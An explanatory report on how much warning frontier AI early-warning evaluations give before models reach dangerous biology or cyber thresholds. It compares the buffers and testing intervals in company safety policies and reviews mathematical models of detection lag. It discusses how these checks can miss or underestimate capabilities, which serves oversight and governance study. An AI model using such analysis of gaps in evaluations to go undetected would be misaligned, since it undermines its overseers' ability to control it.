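# How much warning AI early-warning evaluations give: measuring lead time, 2024 to 2026

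## What counts as a warning, a threshold and a lead time

An early-warning evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, designed so that the model passes it some time before becoming dangerous. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests in areas where a model could help someone cause very large-scale harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. One example comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its biology questions cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

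Developers test early because protections take time to build. Up to 2025, OpenAI could rely on its models being too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Once a model is strong enough to pose those risks, the company must already have filters that block dangerous answers, staff who watch for misuse, and security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It also can't wait for proof of harm, since in biology the proof might be an attack. OpenAI rejected waiting for such proof in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

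Theft leaves less time, because someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as a reason for strong security. Tests also happen at intervals, so a developer that tests one model in March and the next in September has to judge in March whether a model might become dangerous in between.

The companies have responded by promising to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, described its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. The value of such promises depends on how much notice they give. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety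 and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Three policies and their biology thresholds

METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has decided to require stronger safeguards. Three of the policies matter most for the record on early warning.

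Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy first, in September 2023. The version that took effect in May 2025 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) has a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. Anthropic must then apply its ASL-3 standard, which includes protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. The July 2026 version (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) changes the threshold slightly to cover only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, so a model could meet the 2025 threshold without meeting the 2026 one.

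OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. A model reaches the framework's biology threshold, called High, when it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model, and security controls in place while it is developing one. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do.

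Google DeepMind has had its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, and version 3.1 dates from April 2026. Its biology threshold, CBRN uplift level 1, is based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A model reaches this level when, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. The comparison is with a world without generative AI. The 2026 version also has a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm.

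The three thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. OpenAI and Anthropic define theirs by how much a model helps a person, while Google DeepMind uses the amount of expected harm, which presumably also depends on how many people would try and how far they would get. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools also differs slightly from a world without generative AI. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, so each company needs its own set of dates.

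### Five dates

Most confusion about warning time comes from treating five different events as one. These events can happen in different orders.

The warning date is the day a developer first reported that a threshold was near, but companies rarely issue a single clear warning. OpenAI wrote that its research agent, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a phrase that METR quotes. In June 2025 OpenAI announced in a dedicated post that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. Counting from the first statement gives a longer lead time than counting from the second, so a lead-time figure means little unless its author states which event it starts from.

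A model may also pass what Google DeepMind calls an alert threshold, the score on an early-warning evaluation that counts as a warning. Google DeepMind sets these thresholds "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds, and may draw on expert judgement as well as scores. The planned gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Anthropic's first policy gave this buffer a fixed size, which the company later dropped. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", scores which suggest that a model may already have reached the capability threshold, so a model that passes one may have no buffer left. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead requires staff to make the case that a model is far enough below the capability threshold.

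A model passing an alert threshold and the company warning people are separate events. The company may know for weeks that a model has passed before it publishes the result, or it may publish a forecast before any model has passed. Google DeepMind can also respond to an alert by changing the threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level.

Designation is a developer's formal decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold. It is often precautionary, meaning that the developer has not shown that the model crossed the threshold but cannot rule it out. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff cannot show that a model is sufficiently below the threshold, the company acts as though the model has passed it. OpenAI reasoned the same way about cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical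 cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out its Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It also said it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A developer can make a precautionary designation before or after the true crossing, or for a model that never crosses.

The crossing date is the day a model first had the capability the threshold describes, whether or not anyone knew. Nobody has established this date for any of the three biology thresholds. One reason is that testers may not draw out a model's full ability through elicitation, which includes prompting, tools and extra training. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. On the page that lists the versions of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that some of its evaluations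 in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Errors of this kind make the crossing look later than it was.

The last date is when the safeguards are ready. For CBRN-3, this means both the ASL-3 protections against misuse and those against theft. Work on safeguards can start well before a designation. OpenAI's policy is to begin once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has made a formal decision.

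### Four intervals

Four quantities follow from these dates:

- Lead time is the crossing date minus the warning date. It is negative if the warning came late.
- The warning-to-designation interval is the designation date minus the warning date.
- Detection lag is the delay between a model reaching a level and a test showing it.
- Safeguard margin is the lead time minus the time still needed, on the warning date, to finish the required safeguards.

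Only the second of these can be calculated entirely from dates that companies publish, which is probably why people so often mistake it for lead time. It equals lead time only if the developer designates the model on the day the model crosses the threshold.

Even a good test can have a long detection lag. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick biology tests, which is enough to undermine a claim that the risk is low but not enough to prove that it is high. Wet-lab trials, in which people carry out real laboratory work, give better evidence but take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Detection can also lag at the alert threshold if a developer runs the early-warning test some weeks after the model could have passed it, which shortens the warning by the same amount.

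Safeguard margin is the lead time minus the time still needed to finish the safeguards when the warning comes. If *W* is the warning date, *C* the crossing date and *R* the day the safeguards are ready, the margin is (*C* − *W*) − (*R* − *W*), or *C* − *R*. Because *W* cancels out, an earlier warning improves the margin only if somebody responds by starting the safeguards sooner or working on them faster.

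### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer has two models and one biology threshold, and that the following happens within one year. All of it is made up.

| Date | Event | Public on the day? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Model 1 passes the alert threshold | No |
| 1 February | The technical document for Model 1 includes a sentence saying that a later model may reach the threshold; work on safeguards begins | Yes |
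| 1 April | Model 2 finishes training and has the dangerous capability | No, and the developer does not know either |
| 1 May | The developer announces that it expects its next model to reach the threshold | Yes |
| 1 June | The developer designates Model 2 as a precaution | Yes |
| 1 July | The safeguards are ready, and the developer releases Model 2 | Yes |
| 1 October | A laboratory trial confirms that Model 2 gives novices the uplift | Yes |

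The lead time depends on which statement counts as the warning. Model 2 crossed the threshold on 1 April, so the sentence of 1 February gives a lead time of plus two months. The announcement of 1 May, the one newspapers would have reported, gives a lead time of minus one month, because Model 2 had already crossed when the developer announced that a crossing was coming.

An outsider could not have worked out either figure in June, because the crossing could not yet be observed. They could see the interval between warning and designation, which was four months from the February sentence or one month from the May announcement. The May warning therefore looked a month early, although it came a month after the crossing. The detection lag was six months, from April until the trial reported in October, but the developer made a precautionary designation rather than wait for the trial.

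The safeguard margin is minus three months whichever warning is used. On 1 February the lead time was two months and the safeguards were five months from completion. On 1 May the lead time was minus one month and the safeguards were two months from completion. For three months the developer had a model with the dangerous capability but had not finished the protections its own policy required.

Whether that gap matters depends on who had access to Model 2 in those three months. The developer held the model back from the public until July, so the remaining risks were theft and misuse by insiders. If it had tested less carefully and released Model 2 in April, every user would have had access during the gap. When the warning is too short, a developer can fall back on delay. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, the first version included a commitment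 to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

### Four units

So far the intervals have been in calendar months. That is only one of four useful units, and each suits a different question.

- Calendar months answer the question of how long people outside the company, such as governments and public health agencies, had to prepare.
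- Model generations answer the question of how many new models the developer brought out between the warning and the crossing, and so how many more chances it had to test.
- Effective compute answers the question of how much further the developer could scale up its models before one of them crossed.
- Safeguard build time answers the question of whether the warning was long enough to finish the protections.

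Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts this for better methods by measuring how much compute the same performance would have required without them. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute while its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows by a factor of nine.

In the invented timeline, the February warning gave two months of lead time. That is one model generation, or two fifths of the five months needed to build the safeguards. The May announcement gave a lead time of zero generations because the model it described already existed.

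A safety buffer measured in effective compute does not convert to a fixed amount of time. If the buffer is a factor of nine and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the buffer lasts twelve months. At double that rate of progress, which Anthropic illustrates as eighty-one-fold growth in a year, the same buffer lasts six months, but the safeguards may take just as long to build. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

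## How much warning company policies were written to give

A company that tests its models on a schedule, using tests that a model should pass before it reaches a threshold, has in effect chosen a lead time. Anthropic and Google DeepMind put numbers on theirs in 2023 and 2024. These numbers show only what the companies intended. Even if the policies worked perfectly, the minimum warning calculated from the numbers would be a small margin for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind. Both companies have since dropped the numbers.

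### The first schemes

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic explained why a developer that means to stop short of a threshold can overshoot it. Companies train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests can be slow because they probably require fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Anthropic's solution was to add a safety buffer to its tests and run them often enough to limit the overshoot.

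Under the policy, staff would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic set the safety buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

If a model passed the tests and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If staff concluded that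 the tests had been too cautious and had left a buffer of more than sixfold, they would write new tests before resuming training. So Anthropic wanted about a sixfold warning and treated a much earlier one as a fault in the test.

Google DeepMind published a similar design in May 2024. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. According to a footnote, the company would create a buffer by choosing tests it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. At the time, the scheme covered two biology thresholds, one for helping non-experts develop known biological threats and one for helping experts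 develop new ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (18 December 2023) has the shortest compute interval of the three and no numerical buffer. OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

OpenAI recognised that some protections, such as stronger security, need "adequate lead time", and planned to get that time from forecasts. Its Preparedness team would study how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger and report monthly to the company's leadership and board. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the High level, it promised to strengthen security by the time the model got there. In one invented example, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that the cybersecurity risk will reach the Critical level within six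 months, once a new model finishes training. That six-month projection is the closest the document comes to a planned lead time.

The 2023 framework also had a Medium level below High. In biology, a Medium model gave meaningful help to experts, while a High model could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field. A Medium rating would work as a warning if models reached Medium first, but OpenAI did not estimate how far apart the two levels were.

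### The worst case

Suppose a model reaches the capability threshold at effective compute *T*. The buffer is a factor of *b*, so a model starts to pass the early-warning tests at *T*/*b*. The developer retests each time effective compute grows by a factor of *k*.

In the worst case, a developer tests a model just before it reaches *T*/*b*. The model narrowly fails, and the next test comes when effective compute is *k* times as high, at *kT*/*b*, where the model passes. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of *T* divided by *kT*/*b*, or *b*/*k*, before reaching the threshold.

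Anthropic's policy set a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval between tests, both in effective compute, so the guaranteed margin was 6/4, or 1.5. If the threshold is at 100 units, a model starts to pass the test at about 16.7. A model tested at 16.6 units fails, and staff test it again at about 66, when it has to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach the threshold. If a test falls just after 16.7 units, the company gets almost the full sixfold warning.

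For Google DeepMind the calculation gives 6/6, or 1, which means no guaranteed warning. A model that fails the test at 16.6 units is next tested at 99.6, almost at the threshold. The same is true of the three-month rule, because a model that narrowly fails with three months of fine-tuning progress to go is next tested when the three months are up. Tests that fired earlier than the footnote required could have given the company some margin, but the scheme did not guarantee this.

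OpenAI had no buffer, which is equivalent to a buffer of one, so its compute rule gives 1/2. A model that fell just short of High at one test could be about a factor of two beyond it at the next. This figure understates the warning in OpenAI's full plan, which also promised more frequent tests and forecasts but didn't attach a number to either.

| Policy | Compute interval | Calendar interval | Buffer | Guaranteed margin |
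|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x | 1.5x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | None for tests; monthly reports | None stated | 0.5x (model may be 2x past the threshold) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x or 3 months | 1x (no warning) |

Anthropic's 1.5x buffer had to cover several things. Training would continue while staff ran the tests. A half-trained model might score lower than its compute implied because it had not yet been through every stage of fine-tuning. Staff might also discover after release that they had underestimated a model. In the worst case, the warning left for preparing safeguards would therefore have been less than 1.5x.

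The calculation also assumes that only compute grows between tests. But a model could gain almost 4x in compute and almost three months of better fine-tuning, prompting and tools before either rule required a test. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run were worth about 3x a year. At that rate, three months are worth about 1.3x, so total growth between tests could reach 5.3x. That would cut the guaranteed margin from 1.5x to about 1.1x.

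That correction would be unnecessary if the compute figure already included gains from fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 definition included them, but its example of how to track effective compute was a model's error in predicting text, which would probably miss most of the gains from better tools and prompting.

Google DeepMind's scheme has the same weakness and nothing to compensate for it. Neither rule would have required a test of a model with five times the compute and two months of better fine-tuning, though the two gains together could have pushed it past the threshold.

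### Aims and commitments

Google DeepMind aimed to meet its testing intervals but did not commit to them. It gave itself until early 2025 to put the framework into practice, which it expected to be well before the risks appeared. On 4 February 2025 it published a new version without the numerical intervals, so it may never have used the sixfold interval to decide when to test.

Anthropic's wording was firmer about the interval than about the buffer. It wrote that it would test at every fourfold increase and every three months, but only that it had "aimed" for a sixfold buffer. In a review of its compliance a year later, the company reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said the delay had improved their quality.

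In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that in one domain, which it did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer. They had relied on observation and rough predictions because their methods could not predict the buffer's size with confidence. The guaranteed margin depends heavily on that size. If the true buffer was fourfold, the margin was zero, and if it was threefold, a model could have been a third past the threshold when it first passed the test.

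Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, though it added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. The argument from smooth improvement is weaker if capabilities can improve suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned AI behaviour that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

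### Anthropic's revisions

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that higher levels of risk could call for tests at every doubling of effective compute, or for a larger buffer. The October 2024 version of its policy instead removed the sixfold buffer, kept the tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six.

The new process began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had full testing. Under the version of May 2025, which kept these rules, Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable in either of two cases:

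- Its performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated since the last full assessment.

The company measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements directly. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order a full assessment.

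Anthropic gave reasons for each change. The three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The company had also found that specific methods could go out of date as research advanced. Fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company concluded that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be, though it kept the precise buffer as an aspiration.

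Instead of using the number, staff had to argue that the threshold was far enough away. They had to forecast informally whether more training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next full round. They also had to leave headroom for someone stealing the model or fine-tuning it in the months after testing, which Anthropic admitted was very hard to estimate. If a model was only just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were in place. Ideally, staff would finish the assessment within about a month.

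In terms of the calculation above, *k* was still four, but nobody outside the company could know *b*. A warning was guaranteed only if a model judged "sufficiently" far away had a buffer of more than fourfold.

Anthropic was right that a number nobody can measure offers little protection. But it doubled the calendar interval between full assessments, and a longer interval needs a larger buffer. At the company's informal rate of a factor of three a year, six months of improvements after training amount to about 1.7x. Combined with a fourfold increase in compute, the total increase between full assessments could reach almost 7x. Even if the old sixfold buffer had been real, it would not have covered the new interval in the worst case.

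The next big change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy and replaced the testing triggers with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It did so partly because it could not say in much detail, this far ahead, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and partly because it no longer wanted to commit to its strictest safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

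The three-to-six-month interval is between publications, while the old calendar interval was between tests. Neither *b* nor *k* has a value any more, so the worst case can't be calculated. Anthropic also promised separate analyses between reports, for example when it publicly released a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report.

Four smaller revisions followed, and none of them restored a compute interval or a buffer:

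- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic could pause development even where the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave more powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, along with the rules for analyses between reports.
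- Version 3.4 (8 July) allowed each report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication.

Under the July rules, the information in the latest report could be about seven months old just before the next one is due. The analyses between reports fill part of this gap, but less of it for biology than they did in February. In version 3.0, they had to cover any model that Anthropic used only internally if it posed significant risks beyond those of the public models. This applied to every threshold in the policy, including the two for chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, the policy required this only for risks from misaligned models or automated research. Anthropic may still choose to disclose a model's dangerous biology skills before release, but it no longer has to publish an analysis on that ground until it releases the model.

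### Google DeepMind's revisions

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind replaced "every 6x" with "regularly" and added that it would also test any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. This version introduced the term "alert threshold". The alert should come when a model may reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests.

The new definition keeps the logic of the old scheme but drops its numbers. For an alert to cover the time until the next test, the buffer must be at least as large as the interval, or *b* ≥ *k*. The sixfold buffer and sixfold interval of 2024 only just met this condition. Under the policy as written, the worst case is still no warning, and outsiders can no longer check whether the company meets even that standard. The company explained other changes in footnotes, including the removal of autonomy as a separate risk domain, but the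 passage on testing gives no reason for dropping the intervals.

A further version followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling, and that it continued to apply some protections before models reached the thresholds.

Under the April 2026 version of its policy, Google DeepMind does its main assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Staff judge this from features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of the early-warning tests. This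 condition resembles Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule of 2024, but without the factor of four.

The April version also added the lower Tracked Capability Levels. According to one outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. There is a tracked level for biology but not for cybersecurity.

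A tracked level could give useful warning if models reach it well before the critical level, because the company would then have to assess and reduce the risk earlier. But Google DeepMind does not state the distance between the two levels in compute or in months, just as OpenAI did not for Medium and High in 2023. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels. Staff use early-warning tests to judge how close a model is to a tracked level, but no set score triggers an alert before the model reaches it.

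### What is left of the numbers

None of the three companies now has a numerical buffer in its policy, and OpenAI never had one. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and said this was partly because stronger models would take more planning and coordination to safeguard. But its indicative thresholds are not meant to be reached a set distance before the capability threshold.

All three companies' policies also take competitors' actions into account. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies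 adopted similar ones. Such terms make a planned lead time less useful, because a company that gets the warning may have reserved the right to do less about it.

GovAI concluded in its assessment of Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and noted that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. The argument for honesty applies well to the sixfold buffer, since in at least one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to show that the buffer existed. But while the numbers were public, anyone could divide six by six and see that Google DeepMind's scheme guaranteed no warning.

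## Mathematical models of how early or late a test fires

The worst-case margins in company policies assume that a model passes an early-warning test as soon as it has the ability the test measures. But a test can miss that ability, which shortens the warning further. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled how such misses affect the timing of warnings, treating the true danger of an AI system as a hidden quantity that tests detect only some of the time.

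### A hidden danger level

Bova and colleagues model danger on a single scale, *y*. A system's true level rises over time, and nobody observes it directly. Each test targets one point on the scale. A system always fails tests above its true level and may fail tests below it, for instance because the testers prompted it badly. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test. If the true level is 7 and the system passes tests at 3, 4.5 and 6.2 but fails the rest, the estimate is 6.2.

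How far the estimate falls short depends on the test sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), which gives the rate at which tests detect danger around level *y*. A sensitivity of 2 means that evaluators can expect two successful detections for every unit of danger within the system's reach. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is

*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), where the integral runs from *x* up to the true level *y*.

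The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *x* and the true level, and *F* is the chance that every one of them misses. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, this becomes exp(−*k*(*y* − *x*)). With a *k* of 2 and a true level one unit above *x*, the chance is about 14%. (This *k* has nothing to do with the retesting factor in the policy calculations.)

If the capability threshold is at *y*\*, the chance that evaluators have detected a crossing is 1 − *F*(*y*\*). This chance is zero until the system crosses the threshold, then rises as the system improves and more tests come within its reach. The expected lag is the average amount of progress the system makes between the crossing and the first detection. It equals 1/*k* if the sensitivity *k* is constant and the tests have no upper limit. The estimated capability is also below the true level by about 1/*k* on average, so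 quadrupling the sensitivity cuts both the lag and the underestimate to a quarter.

### What the simulations found

In the simplest simulation, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems gain one unit of danger per time step. The strong set of tests is four times as sensitive as the weak set, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. In another simulation, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above a danger level of 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests.

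| Testing | Average lag, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 steps | Close to 0 |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 0.1 |
| Strong up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 0.1 |
| Weak up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 steps | About 0.4 |

Even weak tests catch more than nine in ten crossings if evaluators keep testing well past the threshold. If testing becomes sparse just above the threshold, weak tests miss four in ten.

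The weak tests' average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when there is less testing, even though the testing is worse. This happens because the average covers only crossings that evaluators eventually detect, and many of those that would have had the longest lags are now missed. Any real record of detection lags would have the same bias, since an undetected crossing has no detection date.

Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, with little testing up to level 6 and more above it. The expected lag grew by about one step, because a system could cross the threshold at level 5 and reach level 6 before facing many tests. When they instead moved the threshold above the point where testing thins out, the chance of missing a crossing rose above 80%.

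In a further simulation, developers cut their investment in new tests as competition grows. The early tests track danger well for a while, but their sensitivity collapses as systems outgrow them, so a good early record is a poor guide to how the tests will do later. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for higher levels of danger.

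### From detection lag to lead time

Bova and colleagues calculate how late tests detect a crossing. Their paper does not extend the model to warnings, but the extension takes only one more step. Place the alert threshold a distance *d* below the capability threshold, so that *d* is the safety buffer measured in units of danger. By the same reasoning as before, a test first shows that a model has passed the alert threshold when the model is on average 1/*k* above it. The distance left to the capability threshold is *d* − 1/*k*. If danger grows by *g* per unit of time, then

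expected lead time = (*d* − 1/*k*) / *g*.

The chance that the alert fires before the crossing at all is 1 − exp(−*kd*). With a buffer of one unit, the results are:

| Sensitivity *k* | Growth *g* | Expected lead time | Chance of any warning before the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 86% |
| 2 | 2 | +0.25 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 39% |

With strong tests, the average lead time is half the planned buffer. With weak tests, the average warning comes one time step after the crossing, even though the developer set the alert one unit early. The buffer has to be larger than 1/*k* for the average lead time to be positive. An average of zero is still not very safe, because the alert then fires after the crossing about 37% of the time. A 90% chance of a warning before the crossing requires a *kd* of about 2.3, which means a buffer of 1.15 units with strong tests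 and 4.6 with weak ones.

Doubling *g* halves every lead time, including the negative ones, so the weak tests fire half a step late instead of one step late. The tests are no better, because the model is still on average one unit past the threshold when the alert fires. If the safeguards then take one time step to build, the model will be three units past the threshold when they are ready, compared with two at the slower speed.

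After *g* doubles, a developer with strong tests would need to widen the buffer from 1 to 1.5 to get back to half a step of warning. Better tests alone would be enough only if they were perfect, since a perfect test with a buffer of 1 would give exactly half a step. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to adjust its buffer in this way, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave the company 10% for evaluation frequency, noting that it does not describe the buffer.

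The formula also assumes constant testing, which Google DeepMind's own *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rules out in practice. If a developer tests at fixed intervals, the alert comes half an interval later on average. With strong tests, a buffer of 1 and growth of 1, the formula gives an expected warning of half a time step, and testing once per time step reduces that to zero.

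Nobody can yet put real values into the formula with much confidence. Bova and colleagues reviewed reports by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that published results such as pass rates do not translate into a sensitivity. Sensitivity also depends on the effort put into testing. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use on a test changes both its measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. In an earlier example, from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a set of software tasks with a simple set of tools, while the best public set-up for the same model reached 62.2%.

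### A simulation with cost data

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), a later paper by one of the three researchers, replaced some of the invented numbers with measured trends. It used METR's data on the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In that data, the length doubles roughly every seven months, and a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. At those rates, the cost of a full evaluation also doubles about every seven months.

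Bova simulated a new system every three months from 2025 to 2030. A full evaluation covered tasks from those the system would complete 90% of the time to those it would complete 10% of the time. When the budget fell short, evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first. The capability threshold was a task length of about two weeks.

The simulation compared two ways of scoring the same results. One fits a logistic curve to successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The other sums the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder tasks more weight. This is Bova's version of the usual practice of setting a threshold as a share of tasks solved. The curve detected the threshold crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the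 crossing late and increasingly often missed it altogether.

Fitting a curve probably worked better because a curve can extend beyond the hardest task in the test, whereas a system can't earn points on tasks that evaluators have dropped. However, the simulated systems succeeded and failed according to the same kind of curve that the method fits, which gave it an advantage. Real abilities may not follow that curve beyond the tasks that evaluators can afford to run. Bova also didn't model any shortfall in elicitation, which would delay detection under either method.

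### One danger scale

Both models place every system on one line from less to more capable. General benchmarks offer some support for this. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that a single component explains about 80% of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. In their own backtest on 38 models, forecasting frontier models' scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Forecasting that component first, and then the scores from it, cut the error to 8.2 points.

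The 80% figure comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used three components rather than one to forecast abilities that seem to appear suddenly, and their forecasts were better than those based on model size or training compute. So a few scales may be enough, but it is less clear whether one is enough.

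A scale of general ability also does not measure danger. Bova and colleagues say that the greatest risks come from systems that combine several dangerous abilities, and their model does not represent such combinations. If a biological attack takes both knowledge and skill at fixing failed experiments, an AI model could be strong on one and weak on the other, and its distance from the threshold would depend on the weaker one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes getting around this by using regression to learn how scores on several public benchmarks predict uplift in trials with people. The regression would then forecast the uplift of new models without repeating the trials, which take months.

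Growth along the scale may not be steady either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and finds that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length before answering. The trend may therefore have changed already, along with the amount of time a given buffer provides.

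### False alarms

In Bova and colleagues' model, no system passes a test above its true level, though they acknowledge that real tests can give false positives. A false alarm makes the lead time look longer because the measurement starts before the system is near the threshold. A test that every system passes would have the longest lead time and be useless. False alarms also make it easier to dismiss a true alarm, particularly when there is a deadline.

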